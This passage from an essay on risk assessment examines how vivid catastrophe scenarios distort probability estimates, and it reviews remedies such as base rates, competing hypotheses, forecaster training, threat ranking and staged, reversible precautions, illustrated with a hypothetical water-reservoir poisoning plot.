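The two errors multiply, so the expected loss from the event is 25 times too high and the regulator delays AI by mistake.

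Carpenter and colleagues find that such mistakes are more likely early in the process, when there are few other estimates to dilute a bad one. Suppose the underwriters average their estimates for several stories about the same kind of catastrophe, and only one estimate is inflated. With two stories, the average is $2.6 billion and the total, $10.6 billion, is still over the line. With twenty, the average is $0.44 billion and the total is about $8.4 billion.

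The underwriters' temperament matters even more. If they are as anxious as the writers, the process creates the false alarm, and an analyst who had ignored the story would do better. If they are sceptical, they lower the probability as the catastrophe becomes more extreme. Carpenter and colleagues show that if they lower it enough, their estimate is better than a naive observer's. But Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters make this correction. They say in a footnote that how it is made lies outside their analysis and would probably depend on the underwriters' experience, expertise and capacity.

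Separation should help because underwriters haven't spent weeks writing the story as if it were true, and they lose nothing by calling another team's plot improbable.

Underwriters still have to read the story, and a story about Poland was enough to sway the forecasters in Istanbul. The American terrorism insurance exercise can't show whether underwriters would do better, because it mainly asks them to estimate losses.

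A planner could make the separation stricter by hiding the story from half of the estimators. That half would estimate the probability of any radioactive bomb in an American city, while the other half would read about the car bomb in Atlanta and estimate the probability of that attack. If the second group's estimate were higher, the planner would have a strong sign that the story had inflated it.

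People making estimates separately can also produce precise figures that mean very little. Montgomery and Nelson quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who once gave a 90% chance that AI would match human abilities between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018. He later called this "complete gibberish" and wondered where he had got the numbers.

If sceptical underwriters habitually lower the probability of very large catastrophes, they will also do so when one is really coming, and might dismiss a true warning. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that people who have imagined many catastrophes may become overconfident and underestimate those they have not imagined.

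### Do detailed stories help or harm?

Carpenter and colleagues want the agency to write "thick" stories, full of causes and possible remedies. This seems to conflict with the conjunction experiments, in which adding a cause often made an outcome seem more probable. Carpenter and colleagues don't discuss those experiments, and their model assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero and that more detail makes the errors smaller.

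The assumption is reasonable when estimating losses, because an insurer can't work out the damage from a radioactive bomb without knowing where it explodes, how much material it contains and which way the wind is blowing.

Detail also helps planners find precautions. In one of Carpenter and colleagues' examples, a terrorist asks an AI to design a poison, makes it in a laboratory and spreads it through New York subway cars while wearing winter gloves. Unlike the phrase "a chemical attack in New York", these details suggest ways a government could intervene, such as monitoring requests to the AI, checking laboratories for the ingredients or warning passengers.

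One way to resolve the conflict over probability is to use the whole story to estimate losses and find precautions, but only the general type of event to estimate how likely it is. The planner then has to decide what the general type is. Carpenter and colleagues raise a similar question, how much of a story is enough to judge an event's frequency and severity, but leave it open. If the underwriters estimate the probability of a car bomb on one street corner at 11 on a particular Tuesday, it is practically zero, and even a thousand such stories would add almost nothing to the total. But if they estimate the probability of a radioactive bomb in any American city, and the next story describes one in Chicago, adding the two estimates counts the same threat twice.

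They partly answer this in their section on limitations. They admit that writers may favour dramatic events, or events like ones they already know, and suggest using varied teams and auditing how the teams choose their stories. They argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. This is true if the underwriters judge the new scenarios well, but otherwise the regulator can end up worse off, as in the false alarm above.

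They also warn regulators not to impose the strictest measures just because an exercise ended in apocalypse. They say a worst-case scenario should account for how people would respond. That would have changed Dark Winter considerably, since its death toll depended on how quickly the authorities contained the disease.

### Starting from base rates

Another safeguard is to estimate, before reading the story, how often that kind of event happens. *Better forecasting*, a set of course notes, reports that the best forecasters in a large tournament tended to start with such an estimate and only then look at what was special about the case. The water company would first estimate how often anyone poisons a reservoir, then adjust that figure for the missing keys.

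The notes also describe a mistake that a board can easily check for in its own estimates. Ordinary forecasters gave about the same probability that an event would happen within six months as within twelve, while better forecasters adjusted for the longer period. The board could estimate the probability of poisoning over the next year and, on another day, over the next ten years. If the risk is small and steady, the second estimate should be nearly ten times the first. If the two are about the same, the board is probably judging how convincing the story is.

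Base rates can hide a true warning when the threat is new. Suppose nobody has poisoned the company's reservoir in fifty years. If the yearly probability were 5.8%, there would still be a 5% chance of fifty quiet years, because

(1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The reservoir's own record therefore can't rule out a probability more than ten times the company's threshold of 0.5%. If a thousand similar reservoirs had all been safe for fifty years, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 0.006%. But that limit holds only if the reservoirs are similar and the future resembles the past.

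The choice of category matters too. In early 2001, an analyst who counted airliners that terrorists had crashed into buildings would have found almost none, while one who counted suicide attacks with any vehicle would have found many and might have taken the warnings more seriously.

### Rival stories and competing hypotheses

A planner can also ask someone to write a story in which nothing bad happens. In the experiment on one-sided legal arguments, students became much less biased when they had to think about how strong the other side's arguments might be. But Tetlock's experts became less accurate after considering many futures, so the planner should make sure the probabilities of the rival outcomes always add up to 100%.

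The danger is that people can invent an innocent explanation for any warning. Suppose the dismissed employee has kept his keys, bought poison and drawn a map of the reservoir. He could have forgotten to return the keys, bought the poison for rats and drawn the map as a hobby. The conjunction rule applies to this story too, so each coincidence in it should make it less believable. Applying the rule to both stories lets the board compare them fairly.

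Intelligence analysts use a more formal method called analysis of competing hypotheses. They make a table with the explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, and mark how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. They then focus on the evidence that fits some explanations better than others. Analysts using this method on Iraq's aluminium tubes would have paid less attention to whether the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge and more to the fact that they matched Iraq's earlier rockets.

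But analysts fill in the table themselves, and a coherent story can influence their entries. An analyst convinced that the tubes were for centrifuges could mark their strict specifications as strong evidence against rockets. The table also leaves out base rates unless the analysts add them. And if they choose the explanation with the least evidence against it, an attacker who hides his preparations well may look innocent.

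### Training forecasters

The best experimental evidence on improving judgement comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports its first two years. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned participants to probability training, scenario training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

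Probability training taught people to use base rates, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. Scenario training was very different from reading a single frightening story. It taught people to imagine more possible futures, but also to avoid predicting too much change and to keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 100%.

Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens ((0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)²) and 1.62 if it doesn't. The table shows average scores for first-year forecasts made in the first week of a question.

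| How people worked | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone, but seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| In teams | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Over the whole year, people with either kind of training did better than people with none, and probability training had a small advantage. That advantage is uncertain because a later analysis by the same team, which included only people who had attempted more than 30 questions, found no difference between the two courses.

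In the fourth year, the team asked trained forecasters which principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes, the groups of similar cases used to calculate base rates, were more accurate than average. This supports starting from base rates, but the forecasters chose when to do so, and those who did may have been more skilled anyway.

A good tournament score doesn't guarantee that a forecaster will recognise rare threats. Suppose each of many threats has a 1% chance of happening. A forecaster who gives each one 1% has an average Brier score of 0.0198, while one who calls them all impossible scores 0.0200, which is only slightly worse. But if the water company believed the second forecaster, it would reject a measure worth $2 million a year after costs.

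The winning team also adjusted its combined forecasts by moving them towards 0% or 100%. *Better forecasting* gives the example of raising 70% to 85% and lowering 30% to 15%. The reasoning is that each forecaster has only part of the information and would be surer with all of it. The adjustment works only if the forecasters know different things. If ten board members have all read the same consultant's story, the adjustment could magnify the story's influence. It could also push a low but correct estimate below the threshold for acting.

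### Choosing among hypothetical threats

Planners can't respond to every scenario that a workshop produces. *Emerging Threats and Security Planning* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2009) suggests that planners decide which ones deserve attention by first asking whether a new threat is a "niche threat" that existing security can deal with. If it is, they handle it that way. They then rank the remaining threats by how easily an attacker could carry them out.

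For the water company, a stranger who climbs the fence with a bottle of weedkiller might be a niche threat, because the fence, guards and water tests are already in place. The dismissed employee's six-step plot would go into the ranking, probably near the bottom. Each extra step makes a plot harder to carry out, so ranking plots by how easy they are to carry out counteracts the tendency to find a longer story more convincing.

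The probability of an attack depends on whether anyone has a reason to carry it out, as well as on how easy it is. Many people could easily damage a water pipe, but few want to. The ranking could also put a difficult attack with terrible consequences too low. And a planner in 2000 might have classed an attack using an airliner as an ordinary hijacking and assumed that existing airport security would deal with it. Jackson and Frelinger allow for this by excluding threats from the niche category if they are unusual enough, reveal important new weaknesses, or are too probable or too harmful. But the planner has to notice that a threat meets one of these conditions.

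### Precautions that depend less on the story

A planner can also choose precautions that make sense even if the probability estimate is wrong. One way is to act in stages, as Russell Alexander suggested in 1976 when he proposed making the swine flu vaccine and storing it until the disease spread.

Suppose the water company could spend $200,000 a year on new locks and a contract to install the rest of its security system at short notice. This first stage would prevent $200 million of damage from a poisoning, while the full system would prevent $400 million and cost $2 million a year. The table shows the average yearly gain or loss from each.

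| Yearly probability of poisoning | Full measure | First stage only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $1.8 million lost | $0.1 million lost |
| 0.3% | $0.8 million lost | $0.4 million gained |
| 1% | $2 million gained | $1.8 million gained |

If a good story has raised the board's estimate from a correct 0.3% to 1%, buying the full measure loses the company $800,000 a year, while buying the first stage still leaves it ahead. If the 1% estimate is right, the full measure gains the company only $200,000 a year more than the first stage.

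Staging fails if the threat arrives faster than the planner can finish preparing, which was the CDC's objection to storing the swine flu vaccine. It also fails if nobody has decided what would trigger the next stage, because a board might keep waiting while the evidence grew. The flags in threatcasting could serve as triggers if planners chose ones that distinguish a real threat from a false one.

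Reversible precautions have a similar advantage. The water company can stop paying for an extra guard if an investigation clears the former employee, but it can't recover the cost of a concrete wall. If the warning is true, though, the board may cancel the guard too early because a few quiet months have made the threat seem imaginary.

Finally, a precaution may be worth its cost because it helps against several threats. Suppose a backup water supply costs $1 million a year and would prevent $100 million of damage whenever the main supply fails. If the yearly probability is 0.6% for a burst pipeline, 0.5% for a chemical spill and 0.1% for poisoning, and no two happen in the same year, the total is 1.2% and the backup prevents an average of $1.2 million of damage a year. Without the poisoning, it still prevents $1.1 million, so the board doesn't need to decide whether to believe the story about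 the dismissed employee. The board does need to check that the backup would help if the story were true, because he may also have kept the keys to the backup reservoir.
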